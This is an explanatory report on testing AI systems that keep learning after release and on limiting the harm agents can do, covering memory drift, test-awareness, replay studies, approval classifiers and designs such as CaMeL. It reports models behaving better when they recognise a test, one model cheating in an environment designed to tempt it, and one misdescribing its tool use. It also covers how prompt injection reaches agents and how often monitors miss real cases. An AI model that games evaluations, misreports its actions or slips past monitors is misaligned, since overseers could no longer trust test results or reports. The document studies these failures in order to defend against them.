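An attack success rate, like any other test result, describes a system in the state it was in when someone tested it. Before release, that is the first state, $z_{0,0}$, with an empty memory store and the weights the developer is about to ship. Users meet later states. After three months, one person's assistant may hold 200 notes about her business, and another's may hold a mistaken belief about his medication. The test measured

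$$p(\cdot \mid z_{0,0}, x),$$

but these two people get answers from $p(\cdot \mid z_{s,t}, x)$, with a different $z_{s,t}$ for each of them.

### Why a safety result expires

Developers train a model, freeze it, evaluate it and then deploy it. Fazl Barez, writing for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, points out that people tend to overlook the freeze, although the evaluation remains valid only because of it. He imagines a coding assistant called CodeBot that passes its safety tests and then learns from its users for six months. Security researchers discuss software flaws with it, so it gets better at exploiting them than its test results suggest. Users who push back against a refusal often have a good reason, so it learns to refuse less. It may also learn to recognise the formal, systematic style of test questions and answer them more cautiously.

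CodeBot is invented, but its loss of refusals resembles what happened in the experiments with harmless memories and self-training. Barez limits the argument to changes in the weights, because people can delete a bad document, and thinks that frontier models are still some way from learning like this. That makes the problem look more distant than it is, because notes alone made agents less safe, and systems with notes are already standard. A bad note is easier to fix than a change in the weights, but until someone deletes it, the old test result is wrong for that user.

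Barez also compares the ageing of an evaluation to a half-life. The comparison is a useful warning that evaluations go out of date, but a half-life implies steady decay at a known rate. The service agent that learned from its ratings behaved well for about 60 conversations before its behaviour collapsed, so its earlier test results suddenly became useless.

The obvious answer is to test again after every change. Chan, in *What happens after we solve continual learning?*, a 2025 lecture, explains why this is hard. Developers publish a model card with each major release, which works like a nutrition label and summarises extensive testing. That testing is too expensive to repeat continually. One of Chan's scenarios is that every company in the Fortune 500 has its own model, which learns about the business and updates every minute. Evaluators would then face

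$$500 \times 60 \times 24 = 720{,}000$$

new versions a day.

A system that learns from everything it does also learns from being tested, so repeated testing may teach it to pass the tests without making it any safer. This can happen even if nobody tells it the score, because an agent that takes notes on its tasks may take notes on the test questions. Testers can avoid this by testing a copy of the system and discarding the copy afterwards.

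Filters and monitors that run after release also have this problem. Pacchiardi and colleagues point out that developers calibrate them on the release version. A monitor may therefore raise false alarms about things the system has since learned to do properly, and miss faults it has recently developed.

### Simulating many histories

In medicine, researchers have proposed running standard tests on devices while they learn. That is possible for a device with one well-defined task, but a general-purpose assistant has countless tasks and a separate history for each user. Pacchiardi and colleagues therefore propose testing a sample of possible histories before release and using the results to forecast what happens afterwards. Their method has six steps:

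1. Evaluators put many copies of the system in a sandbox and take each one through a long series of sessions.
2. The inputs come from fixed scripts, from simulated users who react to the system's answers, or from the system's own choices about what to do next. Scripts also let evaluators try deliberate attacks.
3. Each copy gets feedback and learns from it in the same way as the real system, whether by writing notes or by changing its weights.
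4. At regular intervals, the evaluators pause learning and measure the copy's abilities and tendencies.
5. They use the records to train a monitor. Each training example contains the system's state at one moment, the interactions that followed and the results of a later test. The monitor learns to predict the later results from the rest.
6. After release, the monitor forecasts where a live system is heading and how uncertain the forecast is. It should also warn when a system is becoming harder to predict or when someone seems to be steering it on purpose.

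The simulated histories show which kinds of behaviour the system can develop and how often ordinary use leads to each. The forecasts matter more against attackers, because attackers won't behave like typical users.

Pacchiardi and colleagues summarise the test results as a behavioural profile of capabilities and propensities, as psychologists describe people by their traits instead of their life histories. The profile leaves out individual facts because each matters only in particular situations, so the method is less useful against some kinds of memory poisoning. For example, a planted note with the wrong bank account number could cause the system to send a payment to a thief without changing any score in the profile.

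The paper proposes the full method but doesn't include a trial of it, though some of the parts exist. Bigelow and colleagues built a statistical model that predicts how a language model's behaviour will change as evidence accumulates in its context window. The experiment with the service agent also resembles one simulated history. An evaluation that stopped after 50 conversations would have passed the agent, so the length of the histories matters as well as their number.

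### Small differences that grow

A forecast is possible only if similar systems with similar experiences end up behaving similarly. Chaotic systems break this rule. The equations that govern the weather are well understood, but long-range forecasts still fail because tiny differences that nobody can measure keep growing. If the gap between two copies of a system grows in this way, then after $n$ sessions it is

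$$d_n = d_0\, e^{\lambda n},$$

where $d_0$ is the gap at the start and $\lambda$, the Lyapunov exponent, sets the speed of growth. Suppose the gap doubles every session and starts at 0.1% of the largest possible difference. After ten sessions, the two copies have nothing more in common than any other pair. Measuring the starting state 1,000 times more precisely would extend the forecast by only ten more sessions.

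Small differences could grow in a system with memory. One word in a conversation may determine whether the system saves a note, and the note may then affect every later session. Randomness in the model's answers doesn't remove the problem, because small differences can grow in random systems too.

The self-trained models declined gradually, which suggests that forecasts could work, but the service agent collapsed suddenly, which suggests the opposite. A more direct test would be to run pairs of nearly identical copies of a system and measure how quickly they diverge. One diverging pair would be enough to show that the system can be chaotic. Ruling out chaos is much harder, because evaluators might not have tried the situations in which it occurs.

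### More than one place to settle

A system may also have several stable patterns of behaviour, which mathematicians call attractors, and its early experience may determine which one it settles into. One copy of the service agent might settle into granting refunds, while another that got its first high rating for a careful refusal might settle just as firmly into refusing them. Evaluators would learn nothing about the pattern of granting refunds by simulating more copies that start with careful refusals.

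If every simulated history ends well, the system may be safe, or it may have a bad pattern of behavior that only unusual experiences lead to. Varied requests from users may break a weak pattern, but users who reward the pattern will strengthen it. An attacker can search for inputs that lead to the bad pattern, and the system may stay in it long after the attacker has gone.

One objection to the proposal is that no general-purpose learning system can avoid these obstacles. Pacchiardi and colleagues reply that nobody can know this without evidence, and that evaluators should start collecting it from systems that already have memory. They also want developers to choose forms of learning that are easier to predict. For example, under a contractive update rule, two copies that receive the same inputs become more alike. If each session removes 10% of the remaining difference between them, about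 35% of the original difference is left after ten sessions and almost none after 100.

A contractive rule would deal with both obstacles, but it would also make the system forget. If two copies with different pasts become identical after enough shared experience, their earlier pasts no longer affect them. People give assistants a memory so that old experiences will keep affecting what they do. Developers may therefore have to accept some unpredictability to keep memory useful, or limit how much a system can learn between tests.

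Pacchiardi and colleagues also discuss the limits of existing methods. Developers already attack and retrain models before release to see what they might do, but these tests don't account for what a particular system is likely to experience later. Output filters will still catch clearly harmful text, but they may miss a new tendency or detect it too late. For example, an assistant that has become too agreeable can do harm through answers that each look harmless.

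### What 300 good histories can show

Suppose evaluators simulate 300 histories and none ends badly. If the true share of bad histories is $p$, the chance of this result is $(1-p)^{300}$. The 95% upper limit is the value of $p$ at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/300} \approx 0.0099.$$

If evaluators test 300 histories and none ends badly, they can say with 95% confidence that less than about 1% of histories end badly. Among a million users, that still allows up to about 10,000 bad cases. The limit is roughly three divided by the number of histories tested, so lowering it tenfold requires ten times as many histories.

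| Histories with no bad outcome | 95% upper limit | Bad cases still possible among a million users |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

With 100 conversations per history, the third row would require three million simulated conversations, plus the tests at each interval.

These limits assume that the tests detect every bad outcome. If they detect only half, the limit for 300 histories doubles to about 2%. The limits also assume that the histories are independent. If the same language model plays every simulated user, the users may all have similar habits, and 300 histories could then provide much less information than 300 independent ones.

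The most important assumption is that real histories resemble the simulated ones. Suppose 5% of the million users, or 50,000 people, do something that the simulation left out, such as sharing one assistant among a whole family. The calculation doesn't cover them, so all of them could have a bad outcome without contradicting the test result. It also doesn't cover attackers, who choose their inputs instead of drawing them at random.

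### Five practical options

Evaluators can already use simpler methods before a full version of the proposal exists, though checks on internal mechanisms are less developed than the rest.

| Method | What it can detect | Main cost | Main blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed tests on every checkpoint | Loss of a known skill or safeguard | Computing time for each version | Faults the tests don't cover, and the effects of users' stored data |
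| Tests with realistic memories loaded | Changes caused by stored notes | Getting lifelike memories and repeating the tests with each | Memories unlike the samples, and later changes |
| Replay of recorded sessions | How a new version handles real requests | Private data and realistic simulated tools | Rare failures, and how users would have reacted |
| Sampling after release | What changed systems do in real use | Privacy and reviewers' time | Failures that leave no record, and any harm done before detection |
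| Checks on internal mechanisms | Early damage to a known safeguard | Research to find the mechanism | Mechanisms that nobody has found |

Fixed tests are the easiest to automate, and Cursor runs them before each release of Composer. They work best when evaluators compare each checkpoint with both the original release and the previous version. Because correct answers can change over time, Chan suggested metamorphic testing, which checks whether a system treats equivalent cases in the same way. For example, a driverless car should obey the law equally well by day and by night, and testers can check this even if the law has changed. A travel agent's refund decisions shouldn't depend on the customer's name, whatever the refund policy is. Chan warned that researchers hadn't yet applied this method to continual learning and that it probably wouldn't be enough by itself.

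Loading memories into a test addresses the weakness that matters most for today's assistants. Evaluators run the same questions with an empty memory store and with several realistic ones, then compare the results. The experiments on harmless notes worked this way, so the method is practical. Choosing the memories is difficult because real ones are private and invented ones may be too short or too tidy. Testing with 20 memory files also takes 20 times as many runs as testing with one, and it covers only 20 states.

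Existing benchmarks offer limited help. Xuan, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Interactive Evaluation Requires a Design Science*, found that tests combining tools, users, memory and changing environments were relatively rare. They also found that many benchmarks record everything an agent does but score only whether it succeeded. To detect gradual change, an evaluator also needs to score how the agent worked, including whether it noticed and repaired its mistakes, because the way it works may get worse before its success rate does.

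### Replaying real conversations

Replay has the strongest published evidence. In OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the company takes a recent conversation, removes the old model's last answer and has the new model write a replacement. An automatic grader then checks the new answer for bad behaviour. The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from users who had agreed to let OpenAI use their data to improve its models.

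Before releasing GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI recorded predictions of how often 20 kinds of bad behaviour would occur, and later compared them with the rates in real use. It also made predictions for earlier models after the fact. The typical error across both sets was a factor of 1.5, so if the predicted rate was 15 in 100,000, the actual rate might be 10. The worst errors were around a factor of ten. Replay was better than OpenAI's usual difficult test questions at predicting which problems would become more or less common.

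The method can find faults that nobody thought to test for. It would have revealed "calculator hacking" in GPT-5.1, where the model used its browser tool as a calculator while presenting this as a search. But the method can't reliably measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of a million.

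Agents are harder to replay because their tools can change real files or websites. OpenAI had another language model imitate the tools' responses, and gave it the original record, a copy of the code and a database of past tool calls. OpenAI tested this on 120,000 records of employees' work with agents. A second model then tried to tell the simulated sessions from real ones. It was wrong 11.6% of the time when the simulator lacked the extra material and 49.5% of the time when the simulator had it, close to the 50% expected from random guessing.

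Outside evaluators normally can't see private conversations, so Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, used about 100,000 public ones from the WildChat collection instead. Although the conversations were two to three years old, predictions based on them for three recent models were within about a factor of three of the real rates of misalignment on average. This makes the method a reasonable way for outsiders to check a chatbot, but it is a poor way to check an agent because the errors were about 37 times larger for problems connected with agents.

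Replay has a more basic limitation for a system that learns. OpenAI replaces a single answer, so the test doesn't show how the user would have responded or what the system would have learned from the response. The company found little benefit from simulating several turns, but it was trying to predict how a new model would behave in conversations, not the effects of months of memory. Developers could test real states of the system by replaying a conversation with the memory store the user had at the time, although this still wouldn't show how each state would change afterwards.

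### Watching the system in use

Of the five methods, only sampling after release observes real systems with their real histories. This supports the view in the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* that tests before release remain necessary but more of the effort should go into gradual release and live monitoring. However, the system may already have harmed someone by the time a reviewer sees the problem.

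A random sample can also include too few of the systems that have changed the most. If 1% of sessions come from people with very large memory stores, a sample of 1,000 sessions will contain about ten of theirs. A reviewer looking for the effects of memory should therefore sample separately from new, medium-sized and large stores. Otherwise, a serious problem among long-term users may look like a few isolated mistakes.

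Counting complaints is not an adequate substitute for evaluation. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses driverless cars to show why. A company whose cars drive more miles will report more crashes even if each mile is equally safe, and companies may also differ in which events they record and how easy their roads are. Complaints about assistants have the same problems. If complaints double while use triples, the rate of complaints has fallen by a third.

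Companies can also turn the failures they find into tests. OpenAI did this after incidents with a model that worked on long tasks, and tried to make the tests as long as real tasks. The model's improvement on these tests carried over to production, where it behaved more safely. This is good evidence for the approach, although tests built from past failures are best at finding similar failures.

### Looking inside the model

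Barez hopes that evaluators will eventually be able to check the mechanisms behind a behaviour instead of testing the behaviour itself. This would be like checking whether a car's brakes are still connected while its engine is changing. If researchers knew which 50 features inside a model made it refuse harmful requests, they could inspect those features after every update. They might then see a safeguard weakening before the model failed any test.

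Probes are a simple, existing way to monitor a model's internals. They are small programs that read the model's internal activity and estimate, for example, whether a request is harmful. Chan notes that probes perform about as well as monitoring with a separate language model, using a fraction of the compute. But a probe that works on the release version may stop working when the weights change, because the model may represent the same idea differently. Barez accepts that researchers don't yet have mature methods for following a mechanism through a series of updates.

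Checking the weights would also miss the effects of memory. When notes make an agent less careful, its weights don't change, so every safeguard in them is still there. To see the difference, researchers would have to study the model's internal activity while the notes are in its context window, so they would again have to choose realistic notes.

OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes a combination of fixed tests, monitoring during training and use, and deliberate attempts to make models misbehave. Combining these methods makes sense because they fail in different ways. For a company that runs an assistant with memory but can't inspect the model's internals, the best use of limited time is probably to run a small set of tests on copies of real memory stores, with permission, and to review a sample of sessions from long-term users.

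### When a model recognises a test

All of these methods except sampling real use depend on the system behaving in the test as it would elsewhere. Recent models increasingly consider whether someone is testing them. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) presents its latest findings on this. In one test before release, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was in an evaluation in 96% of runs, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings. An earlier model, Mythos Preview, privately considered this in about 29% of transcripts, according to the Institute for Security and Technology. The tests differed, so the two figures don't measure a trend.

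A model can consider that it may be in a test without acting on that thought. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses a stricter measure from Anthropic's own audits, the share of transcripts in which signals inside the model connect its awareness of a test to a specific choice it made. The figure was 43% for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or whether it made the behaviour look better or worse, so readers can't correct the results for it.

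*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a test of Claude Fable 5.2 in an environment designed to tempt it to cheat. The model cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when an extra line said that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line barely affected Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. peralice did the work in a couple of days, used one environment for this comparison and calls the results tentative.

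A low score may therefore mean that the model behaves well or that it recognised the test. Suppose a model believes it is in a test in 90% of test runs. It breaks a rule 1% of the time when it believes this and 20% of the time when it doesn't. The test will report

$$0.9 \times 1\% + 0.1 \times 20\% = 2.9\%.$$

If the model never suspects a test in real use, its true rate is 20%, about seven times as high.

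Recognizing a test can also make a model look worse. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared six models in safety tests and in similar situations in real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation was for made a large one. A correct description improved its results, and a false one made them worse. The models with the largest gaps between tests and real use also guessed the purpose wrongly most often.

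This may also explain peralice's result, because Fable 5.2 learned from the extra line both that it was in a benchmark and that the benchmark measured behaviour. If so, evaluators should record what a model thinks a test measures, not only whether it suspects a test. They should also be careful about always correcting scores in the same direction, since a model that misunderstands a test's purpose may do worse in the test than in real use.

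In replays of the July incident at AISI, Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were simulated but gave invalid grounds. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recommends that evaluators treat bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model mentions a simulation. A model that wrongly decides it is in a simulation could do the same thing in real use, so a bad result shows that a failure is possible, though its frequency in the test may be a poor guide to its frequency elsewhere. Good behaviour in a test that the model has recognised is much weaker evidence, because the recognition may be the cause.

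More realistic tests reduce the problem. In the replay study, GPT-5.2 labelled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones as tests, so it evidently couldn't tell them apart. It labelled almost 100% of the traditional test material as tests. OpenAI hasn't shown that this will hold for newer models, which may be better at noticing small differences.

Evaluators also rely on a model's written reasoning to tell whether it suspects it is being tested. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, report that many of the properties that let people monitor models are weakening, some faster than AISI expected. If models write down less of their reasoning, fewer may mention a test even if just as many recognise it.

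Memory could make it easier for an agent to recognise tests. An agent that has worked for a company for six months has notes about colleagues, projects and past mistakes. If evaluators test it with an empty memory store or a few invented notes, the difference from normal work may suggest to the agent that it is being tested. Evaluators could remove this clue by using a copy of a real memory store and deleting any notes from earlier tests.

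## How can the harm be limited when an agent is misled or makes a mistake?

No evaluation can rule out failure, so a company also has to decide how much damage a failing agent could do. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for security managers, uses the term "effective blast radius" for the harm that is still possible when all the controls are working. It also recommends working out the most serious action an agent can complete before a person or another system has to make a decision.

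Suppose the travel company's payment system rejects any refund above £20 and stops after ten refunds a day until a manager approves more. The agent can then lose at most £200 a day in refunds without a manager's approval. This limit works whether an attacker misled the agent or the agent misread a booking, even if nobody knows which happened. The payment system enforces the limit, so nothing the model reads can change it.

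### Sandboxes

A sandbox can restrict an agent's access to files, programs and the network, so most of the damage from a hostile or mistaken command stays inside.

Network limits can stop attacks, but they also block legitimate work. *HarnessSecurity-Bench* (2026) tested the protections built into coding agents. In one task, the agent had to repair a project's list of software packages, which meant downloading some of them. Turning on Claude Code's network limits cut attack success from 100% to zero over ten trials, but useful work fell from 96% to 76%. In one run, the repair passed every local check, but the sandbox had blocked the download. A company can add the download site to a list of permitted addresses, but someone then has to maintain that list. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxing as safe but high-maintenance for this reason.

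Other built-in protections were less effective. In a separate group of tests, they reduced the attack success rate from 100% to 48.3% in OpenAI's Codex and from 81.7% to 66.7% in Claude Code, with no loss of useful work.

A sandbox also can't stop an agent from misusing a permitted action. If it lets the agent send email, a misled agent can still email confidential data, as Tallam and Miller (2025) point out in *Operationalizing CaMeL*.

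### Permissions that expire

Least privilege means giving a system only the permissions its current task needs. OpenAI recommends creating a record that links each task to the agent and the person who requested it. The agent exchanges this record for a short-lived credential that works for one resource and one kind of action. For example, an agent that changes a customer's flight might get access to that booking for ten minutes instead of permanent access to the whole database. Someone who stole the credential could use it only on that booking, and only until it expired.

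Narrow permissions can still allow an action that nobody wanted. In OpenAI's example, an agent that processes invoices notices that a subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it. The agent is allowed to pay that supplier and the amount is within its limit, but nobody asked it to sign a contract. OpenAI proposes requiring separate approval for any new commitment.

Temporary permissions are inconvenient for recurring work. Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from an industry body, gives the example of an agent that updates a calendar from the user's inbox every day. If its access expires after each task, someone or something has to renew it daily. Some developers also offer a "logged out" mode, in which the agent works without the user's credentials. This protects the user's accounts, but the agent can't do anything that requires logging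 in.

Permissions can sometimes be tightened without preventing more useful work. *Ajar* (2026) measured how much unnecessary access different defences left open and how many harmless tasks each one prevented. Two defences that left almost the same amount of access open differed by 37 percentage points in the share of tasks completed. A company that compares defences may therefore find one that is just as strict and much less disruptive.

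### The Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) limits combinations of abilities. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, Meta says, an agent should have at most two of these three properties in any one session:

- A: it processes untrustworthy inputs.
- B: it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change things or communicate with the outside.

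An agent that needs all three properties should not act without a person's approval or another reliable check. The rule builds on the dangerous combination of capabilities that Willison described, but its third property is broader because it includes changing things as well as sending data out.

A full email assistant has all three properties, since it reads strangers' messages, searches a private inbox and sends replies. Meta describes three ways to remove one of these properties.

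| Property removed | How the assistant works | What the user gives up |
|---|---|---|
| A | It reads messages only from trusted senders | Help with mail from anyone new |
| B | It has no access to private data or sensitive systems | Answers based on past correspondence |
| C | It writes only to trusted recipients, or a person approves each draft | Fully automatic replies to everyone else |

Each version prevents a stranger's email from making the assistant forward the inbox to an attacker. The third is probably the most useful for ordinary office work, but a list of trusted recipients protects better against data theft than against deception. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) notes that a message sent within the company could still ask a colleague to approve something harmful.

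An agent can sometimes change configuration during a session. For example, it might browse the web, then permanently lose the ability to communicate before it opens internal systems. Meta accepts that the rule doesn't cover an agent's own mistakes or false statements in its answers, and that it poorly suits background work, where there may be nobody to approve the agent's actions. The rule also applies to one session at a time, so a memory store that carries a stranger's text into a later session could restore a property that the designer had removed.

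### Six ways to separate reading from acting

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, from universities and companies including ETH Zurich, Google and IBM, start from a stricter principle. Once an agent has taken in untrusted text, it should be impossible for that text to trigger a consequential action. They doubt that a general-purpose agent can meet this standard with current models, so each of their six design patterns limits the agent's flexibility.

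| Pattern | How it works | What it leaves open | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model chooses from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | A wrong choice from the list | Developers must foresee every action |
| Plan then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before it reads outside data | Outside text can alter what a call contains, such as the body of an email | The plan can't adapt to what the agent finds |
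| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | A document can get itself wrongly sorted | The task has to split into small, similar parts |
| Dual LLM | One model plans and uses tools, and another reads outside text but has no tools | The second model can return false content | The planner works without seeing the text |
| Code then execute | The model writes a program that calls tools and passes outside text to models without tools | As for Dual LLM | The program has to anticipate what may happen |
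| Context minimisation | The software removes the user's request before the model writes its reply | The request can still influence the first action | The reply can't draw on the user's exact words |

Suppose an agent has to find this month's invoices and email them to the accounts department. With map-reduce, a model reads each file separately and answers only whether it is an invoice. A malicious file can still be mistaken for an invoice and sent, but it can't make the agent open or send other files.

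Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think that fixing the plan in advance would make an email assistant only slightly less useful, because strangers' messages should rarely determine which actions it takes. The plan does need some flexibility. For example, it can't specify how many emails to send when a user asks the assistant to tell regular collaborators about a holiday. The patterns are much less suitable for the context-dependent tasks that Wang and colleagues studied, such as following an installation guide.

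### How CaMeL works

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind published in 2025, is the best-known code-then-execute design. Willison (2025) explains in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* how it builds on the dual LLM pattern, which he proposed in 2023. Suppose a user asks the agent to find Bob's address in the latest email and send him a reminder about tomorrow's meeting.

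1. A *privileged* model reads the user's request but none of the user's emails. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python that fetches the email, extracts the address and sends the reminder.
2. A custom interpreter, the software that carries out the program, fetches the email. It stores the text where the privileged model can't see it and marks it as untrusted.
3. A *quarantined* model, which has no tools, reads the email and returns an email address.
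4. The interpreter marks the address as untrusted too, because it came from the email. These marks are called capabilities, and they record where a piece of data came from and who may read it.
5. Before sending anything, the interpreter checks its rules. If the address is on the user's trusted list, the reminder goes out. If not, the user has to approve it.

An instruction hidden in the email can't add a step, because the program was complete before any model read the email. The email could still supply a wrong address. The rule in the last step, which Willison's original design didn't have, is meant to catch that.

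Computer scientists call the first protection control-flow integrity. Outside data may determine which branch of the program runs, but it can't add new branches. This protection doesn't depend on recognising an attack, so CaMeL offers a kind of guarantee that a screening model can't.

### What CaMeL prevents and what it costs

Tallam and Miller report that CaMeL completed 67% of the tasks in AgentDojo. *SecureClaw* (2026) later tested an adapted version of CaMeL on the same benchmark. None of 629 attacks succeeded, but the agent completed only 29 of 97 harmless tasks.

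The setup may explain part of the difference. CaMeL's program has to process a tool's results before any model has seen them, so the tool's description must specify their exact format. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) had to add these descriptions to get reasonable performance in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*.

They tested five models with and without CaMeL on a version of AgentDojo that divides the tools among several agents, with one agent assigning the work. The table shows the attack success rate over 949 attacks per model and setup.

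| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0% | 0% |

CaMeL's guarantee covers one agent and doesn't automatically carry over when agents give each other instructions. Multi-CaMeL addresses this by sending outside data separately from the instruction, so the receiving agent still treats that data as untrusted.

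The benefit looks small for the two strongest models because these attacks rarely worked on them anyway. A guarantee is most useful against attackers who adapt to a model. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that GPT-5.5's result of zero does not mean it is immune.

On a separate benchmark of professional tasks, CaMeL reduced the share of completed tasks by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. For those two models, the reduction with Multi-CaMeL was less than one point larger. Most failures occurred because the agent had committed to a plan before it saw the data. An ordinary agent that finds an unexpected result can make another tool call, but CaMeL can do so only if its program already allows for it. Stronger models seem to write programs that allow for more unexpected results, so the reduction may keep shrinking.

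CaMeL also uses more computation. *CapLite* (2026) compared defences on 15 small models and found that CaMeL used 93,700 tokens per task, while an unprotected agent used 28,000. CaMeL let through 20 of 13,935 attacks. CapLite's own design let through none and used 17,100 tokens per task, while doing about the same amount of useful work.

Someone also has to write the rules and keep them up to date, which could be a lot of work in a company with hundreds of tools. Willison, who has worked on application security for two decades, is nervous about any system that asks ordinary users to think about security policies. CaMeL assumes the user's request is trustworthy, so it isn't designed to protect against hostile text the user pastes in.

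Agents that operate a computer through its screen are harder to protect. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, adapted the design by having the planner write out what to do in each situation that might appear on the screen. The average plan had about 40 branches, compared with four for AgentDojo tasks. The protected agent kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models. Rules about data are also harder to apply, because a click might open a menu or delete a file, whereas a tool that sends email has an obvious purpose. The plan's structure is still fixed, but misleading content on the screen can affect which branch the agent takes, so Foerster and colleagues recommend additional checks.

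### Approval by a person

The simplest safeguard seems to be having the agent ask a person for approval before each risky action. This can stop a mistake whatever its cause, but only if the person notices it, and people often don't.

Claude Code originally asked for approval before it changed files or ran commands. Anthropic first found that users accepted 93% of these requests, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) later reported 97%. Most requests were probably harmless, so the high acceptance rate doesn't prove that people weren't reading them. But the same users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval, which suggests they pay more attention to occasional, substantial decisions than to frequent small ones.

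A research company tested this more directly by hiring 1,053 testers for a coding study and replacing one approval request per session with a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had little to lose, and a careful engineer in charge of a live database would probably do better. The decline during a session is still a good reason to ask people less often and only about actions that matter.

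Many people avoid the requests altogether. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with permission checks switched off.

### Letting software approve

Anthropic's alternative is auto mode, in which a classifier reviews actions in place of the user. *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) announced a preview in March and general availability in July. Auto mode became the default for new sessions on individual and team plans in August, and Anthropic began extending it to most of its Claude apps in late October. Codex has a similar mode called Auto-review.

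Auto mode lets the agent read files and edit those in the current project without review. A classifier checks riskier actions, such as shell commands and web requests. It sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations, which might lead it to approve an action it should block. If the classifier blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the user has to take over.

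In Anthropic's early tests, the classifier blocked 0.4% of harmless actions and missed 17% of real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. At these rates, if ten of an agent's 10,000 actions were dangerous, the classifier would stop about eight of them, along with about 40 harmless ones. The test included only 52 real cases, so the true miss rate could be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to.

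The classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the experiment with paid testers. These commands were meant to be obvious, so the earlier miss rate is probably a better guide to difficult cases. Among flagged sessions from real use, serious harm that the user hadn't asked for appeared in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of sessions in auto mode. This comparison is weaker evidence, because people who choose auto mode may do different work.

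Anthropic also commissioned a prompt injection test from the firm Trajectory Labs. None of 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, but only 0.09% succeeded on average without it, so the test provides little evidence of how much protection auto mode adds. The results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol are more informative, because attack success fell from 19.03% with full access to 5.83% with Auto-review. The test's designers developed the attacks against an older Claude model, and OpenAI has since updated Auto-review, so these figures are a poor basis for comparing the two companies. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

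### Logs and the ability to undo

Without a log of an agent's actions, a company may not know what to repair after something goes wrong, although a log doesn't prevent harm by itself. OpenAI recommends recording who requested the work, which agent did it, what action it took and where, who approved it, and what changed as a result. Recording full prompts and documents would help an investigation more, but would create another store of private data to protect.

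Stopping an agent doesn't necessarily stop the harm. A credential it has already passed to another service may still work, and cancelling the credential doesn't stop a job that is already running. The company therefore needs to be able to cancel credentials and stop running jobs, and OpenAI suggests practising both before giving an agent broad freedom.

Some actions are easy to reverse. Auto mode lets an agent edit project files freely because developers can review the changes in version control. A coding agent can also propose a change as a draft and leave a person to merge it. Payments are harder to reverse, and disclosing private data can't be undone, so both need a check beforehand.

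A harmful result can also come from several steps that each look normal. *OpenAgentFlow* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which an accounting agent reads payroll data, a finance agent puts it in a budget report and a sales agent sends the report to a customer. The paper's system passes every agent's actions through one shared checkpoint, which tracks where sensitive data came from and records each decision. On 1,220 cases based on AgentDojo, it caught 96.59% of unsafe actions and wrongly interfered with 1.96% of safe ones. It can't check actions that reach a service by another route, so a company gets the full benefit only if it connects all its agents to the checkpoint.

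### Who is responsible for what

In May 2026, security agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published joint guidance called *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services*. It covers risks from an agent's own behaviour as well as outside threats, according to NCSC-NZ. In a passage quoted by the company TinyFish, the agencies advise organisations to "assume that agentic AI systems may behave unexpectedly" and to put resilience, reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency. They also warn against giving agents broad or unrestricted access and recommend starting with low-risk tasks, according to the news site TechInformed.

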